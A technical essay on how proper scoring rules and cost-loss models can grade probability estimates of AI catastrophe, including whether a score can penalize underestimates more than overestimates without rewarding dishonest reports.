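# Scoring AI catastrophe probability estimates when underestimation costs more than overestimation

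## What is a scoring rule, and when does it reward honest probabilities?

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Meteorologists were the first to need such formulas, to grade forecasts like "30% chance of rain". Economists, forecasting websites and the builders of AI forecasting systems now use the same ones. Scoring rules also matter in AI safety, where people and AI systems publish probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe. An estimate that is too low could do far more harm there than one that is too high, so a grader might want a formula that penalizes low estimates more heavily. The difficulty is doing this without encouraging forecasters to report something other than what they believe.

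A reviewer might have two reports on the same AI system, one putting the chance of a catastrophic failure at 0.1% and the other at 10%. If the system runs for the agreed period without failing, neither report is refuted, because the first gave that outcome a probability of 99.9% and the second 90%. A failure wouldn't have refuted either report, since both gave it a nonzero probability. *The Duality of Entropy/Extropy, and Completion of the Kullback Information Complex* even argues that no probability forecast can be "wrong", because it only expresses the forecaster's uncertainty.

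The outcome gives some evidence about which report is right. A failure is 100 times as likely under the 10% report as under the 0.1% report, so a single failure should shift a neutral reviewer strongly toward the 10% report. But a run without a failure is only 1.11 times as likely under the 0.1% report as under the 10% report, and most runs will have no failure if either report is roughly right.

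The reviewer also can't look up the correct probability afterwards. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out that a doctor can see whether a patient had the event, but never what that patient's probability was. So graders collect many forecasts. The standard procedure, described by Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, is to score every forecast, average the scores, and prefer the forecaster with the better average.

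Luck takes a while to wash out of that average. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, works through events whose true probability is 50%. One forecaster knows this and another is off by ten percentage points. After 100 questions the worse forecaster still has about a 16% chance of being ahead, and after 400 questions about 2%. (Nobody will get 400 tries at an AI catastrophe, which is a problem of its own.)

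### Loss, propriety and regret

Let y = 1 if the failure happens and y = 0 if it doesn't. Let p be the probability the forecaster believes and q the probability they report. The score is a loss L(q, y), so lower is better. Much of the literature, including the standard reference, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), uses rewards instead, with the signs reversed.

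Before the outcome arrives, a forecaster can work out what each possible report should cost on average, given the belief p:

expected loss = p · L(q, 1) + (1 − p) · L(q, 0)

A score is **proper** if the honest report, q = p, gives the lowest expected loss whatever p is. It is **strictly proper** if no other report does as well. **Regret** is the extra expected loss from reporting q when the belief is p. Under a strictly proper score, regret is zero when q = p and positive otherwise.

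*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) also uses regret to measure the effect of an honest mistake. If p now stands for the right probability and q for the forecaster's sincere but wrong one, the same formula gives the expected loss in score. This second reading matters here because a forecaster can report a low number for two reasons. Forecasters underestimate when they report a probability below what the evidence supports, and they deflate when they report one below their own belief because the grading rewards low numbers. Inflation is reporting a probability above one's own belief because the grading rewards high numbers. Hedging is shading a report in either direction to get a better score.

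The original worry was that forecasters would hedge. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, complained that weather forecasters could end up "playing the system" because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to work out the weather. He proposed a score meant to remove that temptation.

### The Brier, logarithmic and linear scores

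For a yes/no event the **Brier score** is the squared distance between the report and the outcome:

- (1 − q)² if the failure happens
- q² if it doesn't

(Brier's own version adds up the squares for both outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.) The expected loss is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Differentiate with respect to q:

−2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q = 2(q − p)

This is negative when q is below p, zero at q = p and positive above it. Expected loss therefore falls until the report reaches the belief and rises afterwards, and the honest report is the unique best one. Expanding the squares gives the same result in a handier form:

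expected loss = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The p(1 − p) part is unavoidable, even for a forecaster who knows the exact probability. The regret is the other part, (q − p)². *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, uses the Brier score for this reason, and contrasts it with ranking agents by trading profit, which an agent can raise by betting heavily on near-certainties.

The **logarithmic score** is −ln q if the failure happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. The derivative of its expected loss is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which also changes sign at q = p, so this score is strictly proper too. It differs most from the Brier score at the extremes. A forecaster who reports 0.1% before a failure loses 6.9, one who reports one in a million loses 13.8, and one who reports zero has an infinite loss.

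Infinite losses are awkward in practice, but *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, shows that capping them makes the scoring rule improper. Its example cap treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 when computing the loss. A forecaster who reports zero then loses 6.9 if the failure happens and nothing otherwise. As a result, anyone who believes the chance of failure is below about 0.27% minimizes their expected loss by reporting zero instead of their true belief. AI risk reports contain probabilities this small. For its experiments, *AlphaBet* specifies a Brier reward, which needs no cap.

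The **linear score**, |y − q|, is improper, though it looks like the most natural choice. Its expected loss is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, or p + (1 − 2p)q. This is a straight line in q, so the best report is 0 for any belief below 50% and 1 for any belief above 50%. With p = 1%, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.0198, and a report of zero has an expected loss of 0.01. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, Jolliffe and Stephenson use the linear score as their example of a score that rewards hedging. A reviewer who graded AI risk reports this way would reward assessors for reporting zero risk whenever they believed the probability of catastrophe was below 50%.

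### Three things "underestimates cost more" can mean

People who want low numbers to cost more could be asking for any of these:

1. A confident miss costs more than a confident false alarm. A report of 0.1% followed by a failure should lose more than a report of 99.9% followed by no failure.
2. A report some distance δ below the belief costs more than a report δ above it.
3. A report ten times too low costs more than a report ten times too high.

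They sound alike and they come apart almost at once. Here is the Brier score for a forecaster who believes p = 1%:

| Report | Loss if failure | Loss if no failure | Expected loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (honest) | 0.980100 | 0.000100 | 0.009900 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.998001 | 0.000001 | 0.009981 | 0.000081 |
| 1.9% | 0.962361 | 0.000361 | 0.009981 | 0.000081 |
| 10% | 0.810000 | 0.010000 | 0.018000 | 0.008100 |

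The reports of 0.1% and 1.9% are each 0.9 percentage points from the belief of 1%, so the Brier score gives them the same regret. But it treats errors of the same ratio unequally. A report of 10% is too high by a factor of ten and a report of 0.1% is too low by the same factor, yet the high report has a hundred times the regret. The same hundredfold gap holds for any belief p up to 10%, because the regrets are (0.9p)² for the low report and (9p)² for the high one. Ratios are usually what matter for rare events, since 0.1% against 1% is the difference between one failure in a thousand and one in a hundred. Judged by ratio, the most widely used proper score penalizes overestimates more than underestimates, which is the opposite of what a cautious grader wants.

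In the column of losses after a failure, a report of 0.1% loses 0.998, but the honest report also loses 0.98. Nearly all of the low report's loss comes from the rare event having occurred, and no sensible report would have avoided it. Comparing that 0.998 with the 0.01 that a report of 10% loses if the failure doesn't happen could therefore give the mistaken impression that the Brier score already penalizes low reports heavily.

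The Brier score gives a confident miss the same loss as a confident false alarm, 0.998. A grader could make the loss for a confident miss about ten times as large by adding 9 whenever the failure happens. But the extra 9 doesn't depend on the report, so it changes neither a forecaster's best report nor any regret in the table. MacKay notes how easy this kind of asymmetry is to build, and distinguishes it from scores that really do treat reports on the two sides differently.

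### What propriety leaves out

The definition of a proper score assumes a forecaster whose only aim is to minimise expected loss, but plenty of forecasters have other aims. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who deliberately chose answers to maximise the chance of coming first rather than to get each probability right. When only first place is rewarded, a bold set of correlated guesses can beat a well-judged set of probabilities. A forecaster who is already ahead may do the opposite. MacKay admits that, while leading a World Cup prediction tournament with a few games left, he submitted more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated, to protect his lead. A bonus that starts at a threshold score causes the same problem. For a proper score to encourage honest probabilities, the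 reward has to rise in proportion to the score.

Even people with no contest to win may not respond as the theory predicts. Economists often elicit beliefs with the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a fixed prize so that a person's attitude to risk shouldn't matter. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, found that when participants had clear information about these incentives, error rates went above 40%, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. Participants were most truthful when the experimenters withheld the numbers describing the incentives. The journal version, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), describes the false reports as biased towards the centre, which would lead somebody who believes 1% to report a higher figure. These were laboratory participants, so I wouldn't assume the same percentages hold for professional risk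 assessors, but the results are a reason to doubt that publishing a proper scoring rule is enough to get honest probabilities.

A proper scoring rule doesn't ensure that a forecaster is well informed, either. Neyman imagines an expert who must give the probability that a biased coin lands heads and can pay for practice flips first. An expert who buys no flips and reports 50% is being honest, and so is one who buys a thousand flips and reports 83%. Both do best by reporting honestly under any strictly proper score, but some scores make it worth buying many more flips than others do. An AI developer that has barely tested its system can likewise give an honest estimate that is of little use.

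An average score can also hide which forecaster is better at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate (the long-run frequency) and 50 about coin-flip events. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips, for an average Brier score of 0.125. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but lowers the score on the coin-flip questions from 0.25 to 0.15, for an average of about 0.1. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster ranks higher, even though a reviewer worried about catastrophes would prefer the first.

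Two proper scores can disagree about the reports this section began with. Suppose one assessor gives 0.1% to each of 1,000 systems, another gives 10% to each, and 30 of the systems fail. The low assessor has the lower average Brier loss (0.030 against 0.034), but the high assessor has the lower average logarithmic loss (0.171 against 0.208). Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and the choice of score has to depend on what the forecasts are for.

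## How do the costs of misses and false alarms turn into a score?

A forecast's purpose depends on who will act on it. Meteorologists describe that person's choice with a simple model called the **cost-loss model**. The user can either pay a cost C for protection or do nothing and suffer a larger loss L if the event happens.

| | Failure happens | No failure |
|---|---|---|
| User protects | C | C |
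| User does nothing | L | 0 |

Protection costs C whether or not the event happens. Doing nothing costs L with probability p, an average of pL. Protection is therefore cheaper when C is below pL, which means p exceeds C/L. That ratio, called the **cost-loss ratio** or c, is the user's decision threshold. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the model to Ångström in 1922. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, credits the decision rule to Thompson in 1952. From the 1960s, Murphy connected the rule to the scoring of probability forecasts.

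Real cost-loss ratios tend to be low. Richardson's examples include 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. Grumm, in *Using Ensemble Prediction Systems for Decision Support Activities*, describes a Pennsylvania institution that could spend $3,000 to $4,000 on overnight overtime to avoid losing more than $1 million if heavy snow closed it. Its threshold was therefore about 0.4%. The forecast was for three to five inches of snow, about one inch fell, and the forecaster felt he had failed. But Grumm puts the chance of more than three inches at roughly 40%, a hundred times the threshold, so paying for the overtime was the right decision.

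In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, Molina and Rudik studied 31 hurricanes that hit the United States between 2005 and 2022. They found that forecasts drive spending on protection, and that forecasts that were too low led to significantly more total damage.

Suppose that delaying an AI release costs $1 million and prevents a failure that would cost $1 billion. The threshold is then 0.1%. An unneeded delay wastes $1 million. A miss costs $1 billion, but even a developer with perfect foresight would have paid $1 million for the delay, so the miss wastes $999 million.

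### A score for one user

To turn this user into a scoring rule, let the user act on the reported probability q and count what they waste compared with perfect foresight. Dividing by L puts the waste on a scale from 0 to 1:

- 1 − c for a miss (the failure happens and q is at or below c)
- c for a false alarm (no failure happens and q is above c)
- 0 otherwise

In the release example, a miss scores 0.999 and a false alarm 0.001. Although the penalty for a miss is 999 times as large, forecasters can't lower their expected loss by exaggerating the risk. If a forecaster believes the probability is p, a report at or below the threshold c has an expected loss of p(1 − c), and a report above c has an expected loss of (1 − p)c. The first minus the second is p − c, so a forecaster whose belief is above c does best with a report above c, and one whose belief is below c does best with a report at or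 below c. An honest report is always on the right side of the threshold, so the score is proper.

If a forecaster believes the chance of failure is 0.05%, releasing the system has an expected waste of about $500,000 (0.05% of $999 million), while delaying has an expected waste of about $1 million. The low report is better for the user even though a miss is much worse than a false alarm, because the 0.1% threshold already accounts for that difference.

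But the score isn't strictly proper. A forecaster who believes 2% can report 0.2%, 2% or 90% and get the same score, since all three reports lead to a delay. Forecasters can therefore inflate any number already above the threshold without penalty. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, found the same weakness in a family of weather scores built from such thresholds, where a badly wrong forecast can get the same expected score as the right one if it stays on the correct side of the relevant thresholds.

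A strictly proper score can still have this problem in practice. Merkle and Steyvers's *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* gives an example that puts almost all its weight near a threshold of 25%. It gives practically equal scores to a forecaster who always reports 85% and one who always reports 50%.

### Adding up many users

Readers of an AI risk report usually have different thresholds. A developer who expects to pay only $10 million of that $1 billion loss has a threshold of 10%, while a regulator who counts the whole loss has a threshold of 0.1%. Let w(c) be the weight a grader puts on readers whose threshold is c.

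If the failure happens, the users who lose are those who didn't act. Their thresholds are at or above q, and each of them loses 1 − c. Adding them up gives:

L(q, 1) = ∫ from q to 1 of (1 − c) w(c) dc

If there is no failure, the users who lose are those who acted. Their thresholds are below q, and each loses c:

L(q, 0) = ∫ from 0 to q of c · w(c) dc

An honest report puts every user on the right side of their own threshold, so it also minimises the total. If w(c) puts some weight on every interval between 0 and 1, however short, then any dishonest report sends some users the wrong way and the score is strictly proper. Those users are the ones with thresholds between the report and the belief, and each adds |p − c| to the regret:

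regret = ∫ between p and q of |p − c| w(c) dc

The converse also holds, with small technical exceptions, so anyone who chooses a proper score also chooses a set of weights on decisions, even if they weren't thinking about decisions. Schervish (1989) proved in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* that a method of this kind covers all proper scoring rules for yes/no events, as well as all simple problems with two possible decisions. Shuford, Albert and Massengill published an earlier version in 1966. The exceptions are that a grader can add a term that depends only on the outcome, like the extra 9 for every failure in the previous section, and that the weight can sit in a lump on one threshold instead of spreading smoothly.

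The Brier score comes from w(c) = 2. The integral of 2(1 − c) from q to 1 is (1 − q)², and the integral of 2c from 0 to q is q². The logarithmic score comes from w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)). In the first integral, 1 − c cancels and leaves 1/c, which integrates to −ln q. In the second, c cancels and leaves 1/(1 − c), which integrates to −ln(1 − q).

Equal weights describe an odd group of users. Half the Brier score's weight is on people who wouldn't protect themselves unless the event was more likely than not. Only 1% is on thresholds below 1%, the range that includes both the snow and the AI release. The logarithmic score puts about as much weight on thresholds between 0.1% and 1% as on those between 1% and 10%. The shape of w(c) determines how far a grader can shift weight toward low thresholds, and whether doing so penalizes underestimates more than overestimates.

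### Comparing forecasters at every threshold

The weights explain why the Brier score in the previous section was better for the assessor who gave 0.1% to each of 1,000 AI systems, while the logarithmic score was better for the one who gave 10%.

Users with thresholds from 0.1% up to 10% never act if they follow the low reports and always act if they follow the high ones. Since 3% of the systems fail, always acting is the better policy for thresholds below 3%, and never acting is better above it. Users with thresholds outside the 0.1% to 10% range do the same thing whichever assessor they follow.

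| User's threshold | Better assessor | Advantage in Brier score | Advantage in logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | Tie | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% to 3% | The one who said 10% | 0.0008 | 0.073 |
| 3% to 10% | The one who said 0.1% | 0.0049 | 0.037 |
| Above 10% | Tie | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank the assessors the same way at each threshold, but they weight the thresholds differently. In the release example, the Brier score ranks the low assessor first, even though following that assessor means releasing all 1,000 systems and losing $30 billion. Following the high assessor means delaying all of them, which costs $1 billion.

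A **Murphy diagram** shows this kind of comparison by plotting each forecaster's average single-threshold loss against the threshold c. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, named it after Murphy, who had drawn similar graphs in the 1970s. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, the first forecaster is at least as good for every user and under every proper score. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the weights. The area under a forecaster's curve is half their average Brier score.

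Ehm and colleagues compared a survey of professional forecasters with a statistical model based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Each gave probabilities of a US recession in the current quarter, for 186 quarters. The survey had the lower loss at every threshold, so no proper score would have put the model ahead, although the statistical evidence for the survey's advantage was clear only at low thresholds.

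Such a clear result may be unusual. Ehm and colleagues also compared ten forecasters' probabilities for 21 world events, using artificial data that Merkle and Steyvers had built to resemble real forecasts. One forecaster beat the other at every threshold in only three of the 45 possible pairs. When Merkle and Steyvers ranked the real forecasters by Brier score and by logarithmic score, the correlation between the two rankings was just 0.15. One forecaster fell from third place to last under the logarithmic score because a few extreme forecasts turned out wrong. With only ten people and 21 events, the exact correlation doesn't mean much.

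### Relative economic value

Weather researchers often turn these expenses into **relative economic value**, which measures how much of the possible saving a particular user gets from a forecast. The calculation uses three average expenses: E(forecast) for a user who follows the forecast, E(base rate) for one who knows only the base rate, and E(perfect) for one who always knows what will happen.

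value = (E(base rate) − E(forecast)) / (E(base rate) − E(perfect))

A user who knows only the base rate either always protects or never protects, whichever costs less. A user with perfect forecasts pays C only when the event is going to happen. A forecast's value is 1 if it is perfect, 0 if it is no better than the base rate, and negative if it is worse. The value usually peaks for users whose threshold equals the base rate, because without a forecast they would expect always protecting and never protecting to cost the same.

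Richardson used this measure on European forecasts of rain five days ahead. A single yes/no forecast had no value to users with cost-loss ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probabilities from an ensemble, which runs the weather model many times with slight variations, helped a much wider range of users. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar pattern for one-day forecasts from an AI system. A single forecast had value for ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, and an ensemble for ratios between 0.01 and 0.89. In both cases, the yes/no forecast didn't help the users with the most to lose relative to the cost of protection. An AI developer who reports only that a system is "not expected to fail" is also giving these users a yes/no forecast.

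An average over users can hide how much a forecast helps some of them. Richardson shows that the Brier skill score (the improvement in Brier score over always forecasting the base rate, as a fraction of the possible improvement) equals the overall value to users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. For heavy rain with a base rate of 2%, the skill score was only 0.06. Yet the users who benefited most got about 60% of the value of a perfect forecast. They had low cost-loss ratios, and an evenly spread group includes few such users.

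Relative economic value can fail to penalize underestimates. Researchers often calculate it by trying every probability threshold and keeping the one that would have served each user best, as in *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on forecasting extreme rain. A forecaster could then divide every probability by ten and get the same score, because the best thresholds would also fall by a factor of ten.

When the user in the release example takes the two AI assessors' reports at face value, the high assessor has a value of 0, because its reports lead the user to always delay, which the base rate also recommends. The low assessor has a value of about −30. If the evaluator instead picks the best threshold afterwards, both get 0, which hides the low assessor's underestimates. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, warns that a user who has to set a threshold in advance may get less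 value than the published curves show. Anyone who has to act on an AI risk report before there is a record of failures to adjust it with is in this position. An evaluator who wants to catch underestimates should therefore calculate value from the unadjusted probabilities.

*Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* (2025) makes the related criticism that relative economic value counts the costs users incur, but not whether the forecast led them to expect those costs. A user who believed the low assessor would have expected to lose an average of $1 million per release, but the actual average was $30 million.

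### When protection is partial or losses add up

The model assumes that protection works completely, that users care only about average expense, and that C and L stay fixed. It can be adjusted if either of the first two assumptions fails. If protection is partial, the relevant loss is the part that protection prevents. For example, if the $1 million delay prevents only $100 million of the $1 billion loss, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 1%. A developer may not know to within a factor of ten how much a delay would help, so the threshold is uncertain. It is reasonable, then, to spread w(c) over a range of thresholds, which is how Merkle and Steyvers interpret their smoother scores.

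Risk aversion lowers the threshold instead. Richardson shows that users who especially dislike large losses should protect at probabilities below C/L, and that the same mathematics applies once utilities replace dollars. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, calculated what such caution would cost aviation users of cloud-ceiling forecasts in Seattle. Expenses averaged 11.2% of the protectable losses under a cautious strategy meant to limit losses over short periods, compared with 10.3% under the strategy with the best long-run average. Perfect forecasts would have reduced the average to 7.8%.

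For rare events, limiting extreme total losses can require many more false alarms than minimizing average loss. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, studied the total loss over many forecasts instead of the average loss per forecast. The main example has 30 daily forecasts of a hazard with a base rate of 1 in 30 and a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. A user who warns more often catches more events but also raises more false alarms. Average loss was lowest when the user warned on 8% of the days without an event. The 99th percentile of total loss, a level that losses exceed only 1% of the time, was lowest when the user warned on 23% of those days.

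On the curve Stephenson assumes, the more cautious setting means acting at a probability of about 3.5% instead of 10%, and warning on about seven days a month instead of three. This protects the user against a very bad month but gives up nearly all the average saving from the forecasts. The expected total cost is about 0.99 times the loss from one unprotected event, compared with 0.81 at the cheapest setting and 1 with no warnings.

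Stephenson also considers what happens as events become vanishingly rare. Forecasts usually lose their skill in that limit, but the cost-loss ratio can't shrink to zero because losses have an upper bound. Warnings then reduce the average loss only if they are issued much less often than the events occur. A user trying to limit extreme losses would issue warnings at a rate closer to the event rate. This is a serious difficulty for threshold-weighted scores, which are all built from average losses. Lowering the threshold can approximate the choices of a user who fears extreme total losses, but no choice of w(c) reproduces a percentile of the total, because a percentile isn't an average of the losses from separate forecasts.

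The third assumption fails when losses compound. In *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes*, Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026) point out that the classical models keep costs and losses the same regardless of what came before, while extremes in close succession can overwhelm infrastructure and emergency services. If a second consecutive miss causes three times the loss of the first, the threshold should fall to a third of its old value after the first miss. False alarms can compound too. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith treat the fable as a cost-loss problem in which the villagers stop responding to warnings.

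Olivetti and colleagues added penalties for both effects and compared two systems from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, one physics-based and one AI. Their assumptions about penalties and prevention costs often led to different conclusions than accuracy alone would have. In some Southern European cities, they found that the physics-based system was better when protection was cheap relative to the potential loss, because it caught more events. The AI system was better when protection cost more, because it raised fewer false alarms.

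A grader can change the weights on misses and false alarms from one forecast to the next. The score stays proper if the grader fixes the weights before each report and bases them only on past outcomes. Basing them on the forecaster's own past alarms is riskier, because today's report would then affect the penalties on later reports, and the forecaster could gain overall by reporting a probability they don't believe.

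## Can a proper score penalize underestimates more than overestimates?

A proper score can penalize an underestimate more than an overestimate of the same size, whatever the forecaster believes, and honest forecasts will still earn the best expected score. But no proper score makes the penalty ten times as large in every case, and for small errors the difference nearly disappears.

Adding a fixed penalty whenever the failure happens, like the extra 9 in the earlier Brier score example, doesn't target underestimates, because it changes neither the best report nor any regret. This assumes, as Neyman does, that the forecaster has no control over the outcome. A developer reporting on its own AI system has some control, so the penalty could give it a reason to make the system safer, but not to correct a report that is too low.

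To target underestimates, the extra loss has to depend on the report, and it has to do so without making the score improper.

### The curve and its tangent

Every proper score for a yes/no event comes from a convex curve. Savage published the best-known version of this result in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery later made it rigorous.

The curve φ(p) is an honest forecaster's expected loss at each belief p, with the sign reversed. For the Brier score, φ(p) = −p(1 − p), a bowl-shaped curve that falls from 0 at p = 0 to −0.25 at p = 50% and rises back to 0 at p = 100%.

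The straight line that touches the bowl at the report q shows the losses from reporting q, again with the sign reversed. Its height at the right-hand edge (p = 1) is the loss if the failure happens, and its height at the left-hand edge (p = 0) is the loss if it doesn't. At any belief in between, its height is the expected loss of someone who holds that belief but reports q. For a report of 10%, the line is at −0.81 on the right edge, −0.01 on the left edge and −0.018 at a belief of 1%. The bowl is at −0.0099 at that belief, so the gap is 0.0081, which is the regret calculated earlier for someone who believes 1% and reports 10%.

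Because the curve is convex, the line never rises above it, so no report beats the honest one. Mathematicians call the gap a **Bregman divergence**:

regret = φ(p) − φ(q) − φ′(q)(p − q)

A fixed fine tilts the curve and all its tangents by the same amount, which is why it leaves every gap alone.

The gap grows with how sharply the curve bends between the report and the belief. The bend at c, φ″(c), is the same thing as the threshold weight w(c), so the formula agrees with the integral from the previous section:

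regret = ∫ between q and p of |p − c| w(c) dc

To penalize underestimates more, then, a grader needs a curve that bends more sharply to the left of the belief than to the right.

### Weights that never rise

Compare a report that is δ too low with one that is δ too high. Writing s for the distance from the belief, the first regret minus the second is:

∫ from 0 to δ of s · [w(p − s) − w(p + s)] ds

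If w never increases as the threshold rises, the bracket is never negative, so the score penalizes the underestimate at least as much as the overestimate for every p and every δ that keeps both reports between 0 and 1. The converse holds for any smooth weight. If w rises somewhere, the bracket is negative for a belief in the middle of the rising stretch and a small enough δ, so the score penalizes the overestimate more.

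The two regrets are equal everywhere only if w is constant, which gives the Brier score or a multiple of it. Savage proved the related result that the quadratic score is the only one whose regret stays the same when the belief and the report swap places. Asymmetry is therefore normal among proper scores, but its direction often changes with the probability. For example, the logarithmic weight grows without bound near both 0 and 1, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out, so it fails the test above 50%.

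A simple weight that passes is w(c) = 6(1 − c). Integrating it gives a loss of 2(1 − q)³ if the failure happens and 3q² − 2q³ if it doesn't. This score is strictly proper, and it favors high reports over low ones by the following amounts:

| Belief | Error in either direction | Regret if too low | Regret if too high | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 points | 0.189 | 0.081 | 2.33 |
| 50% | 10 points | 0.017 | 0.013 | 1.31 |
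| 50% | 1 point | 0.000152 | 0.000148 | 1.03 |
| 1% | 0.9 points | 0.000242 | 0.000239 | 1.01 |

The score in the last row does little to penalize underestimates of rare events more than overestimates. Its weight falls steadily as the probability rises from 0 to 1, but barely changes between 0.1% and 1.9%, so for a belief of 1% those two reports get almost the same penalty. When two reports are off by the same ratio, the score penalizes the overestimate far more. For the same belief, a report of 10% has about 93 times the regret of a report of 0.1%, compared with 100 times under the Brier score.

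It is also easy to penalize the wrong error more heavily. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) considers AI agents that report their own chance of completing a task, and uses weights proportional to c^(α−1)(1 − c)^(β−1). To penalize agents that report a high chance of success and then fail, the paper recommends a small α relative to β, which puts more weight on low thresholds. But by the regret integral, these weights mostly penalize underconfidence more than overconfidence. With the paper's example of α = 2 and β = 4, an agent that believes its chance is 50% has 4.8 times as much regret if it reports 20% as if it reports 80%. A low threshold for success is a high threshold for failure, so a grader who worries about understated risk should put more weight on high success thresholds, for example by swapping α and β.

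### Why the ratio can't be constant

The ratios in the table shrink toward 1 as the errors get smaller, and this happens with any smooth weight. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) expands the regret as a series. Its first two terms are ½w(p)δ² + ⅓w′(p)δ³ for a report that is δ too high, and the second term changes sign for a report that is δ too low. Dividing the underestimate's regret by the overestimate's gives:

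ratio ≈ 1 − (4/3) · (w′(p)/w(p)) · δ

The ratio of the penalty for an underestimate to the penalty for an equal overestimate tends to 1 as the error δ tends to 0. This is because any smooth weight is almost constant over a short enough distance, and a constant weight gives the Brier score, which penalizes both errors equally. For the underestimate's penalty to be even 10% larger, the weight has to fall by about 7.5% over the distance δ. If the belief is 1% and the error is 0.1 percentage points, the weight has to fall by that much between 1% and 1.1%.

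Suppose a grader nevertheless wants underestimates to cost exactly r times as much as overestimates, for every belief and every size of error. Then:

∫ from 0 to δ of s · w(p − s) ds = r · ∫ from 0 to δ of s · w(p + s) ds

Differentiating both sides with respect to δ and cancelling gives w(p − δ) = r · w(p + δ). Any two thresholds a < b are equally far from their midpoint, so the grader needs w(a) = r · w(b) for every such pair.

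Three thresholds a < b < d show why the weight at a lower threshold can't always be r times the weight at a higher one. Comparing a with d directly gives w(a) = r · w(d), but going through b gives w(a) = r · w(b) = r² · w(d). Both can hold only if r = 1, so there is no asymmetry, or if w(d) = 0, in which case the weight is zero everywhere and the score ignores the report. Requiring a ratio of *at least* r doesn't help, because the ratio still approaches 1 as errors shrink wherever the weight is smooth and positive.

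### A step at one chosen probability

A grader can get a fixed ratio for one belief by giving up smoothness there. Start with the Brier weight of 2 and raise it to 20 for every threshold below a chosen probability t. If m is the smaller of q and t, the losses are:

- (1 − q)² + 9[(1 − m)² − (1 − t)²] if the failure happens
- q² + 9m² if it doesn't

This score is the Brier score plus a second score that only counts thresholds below t. The second score is proper but not strictly proper, because it treats all reports above t alike. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) states the general rule that adding a proper penalty to a strictly proper score leaves it strictly proper, so the sum is strictly proper.

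For someone who believes exactly t, every threshold on the low side has ten times the weight of every threshold on the high side. An underestimate therefore costs ten times as much as an equal overestimate, however small the error. With t = 1%:

| Belief | Low report | High report | Regret if low | Regret if high | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.00081 | 0.000081 | 10 |
| 2% | 1% | 3% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 |
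| 2% | 0.1% | 3.9% | 0.00271 | 0.000361 | 7.5 |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.00016 | 0.00016 | 1 |

When a forecaster's belief is away from t, the asymmetry applies only to errors that cross t. For a belief of 0.5%, overestimates and underestimates of equal size get the same penalty up to half a percentage point, because all the thresholds involved carry the same high weight. Even for a belief of 1%, a report of 10% has a regret of 0.0081, ten times that of a report of 0.1%. Under the Brier score the ratio is 100, so the tenfold step in weight reduces the penalty gap but doesn't reverse it.

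The step can't follow each forecaster's belief because the grader sees only the report, q. Putting the step at q would make the loss (1 − q)² after a failure and 10q² otherwise. Someone who believes 1% would then do best by reporting about 0.1%, so the score would reward the low numbers it was meant to discourage. The grader therefore has to fix the step's location, t, in advance, and the natural choice is a probability at which somebody's decision would change.

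### What an asymmetric score changes

A forecaster who knows their own belief should report the same probability under a strictly proper asymmetric score as under the Brier score. The two scores differ when a grader uses them to compare forecasters who are wrong.

Of the two assessors, one gave a 0.1% probability of failure to each of 1,000 AI systems and the other gave 10%. Thirty systems failed. The low assessor has the better Brier score. A tenfold step at 3% reverses the order, with average losses of 0.045 for the low assessor and 0.042 for the high one. With the step at 1%, the low assessor stays ahead by 0.0001. A grader who chose the step's position, t, after seeing the reports and outcomes could therefore choose which assessor wins.

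*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) shows when such reversals are possible. Its main results are about forecasts of an average, but they also apply to probabilities, because the probability of an event is the average of a variable that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't (*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, 2009).

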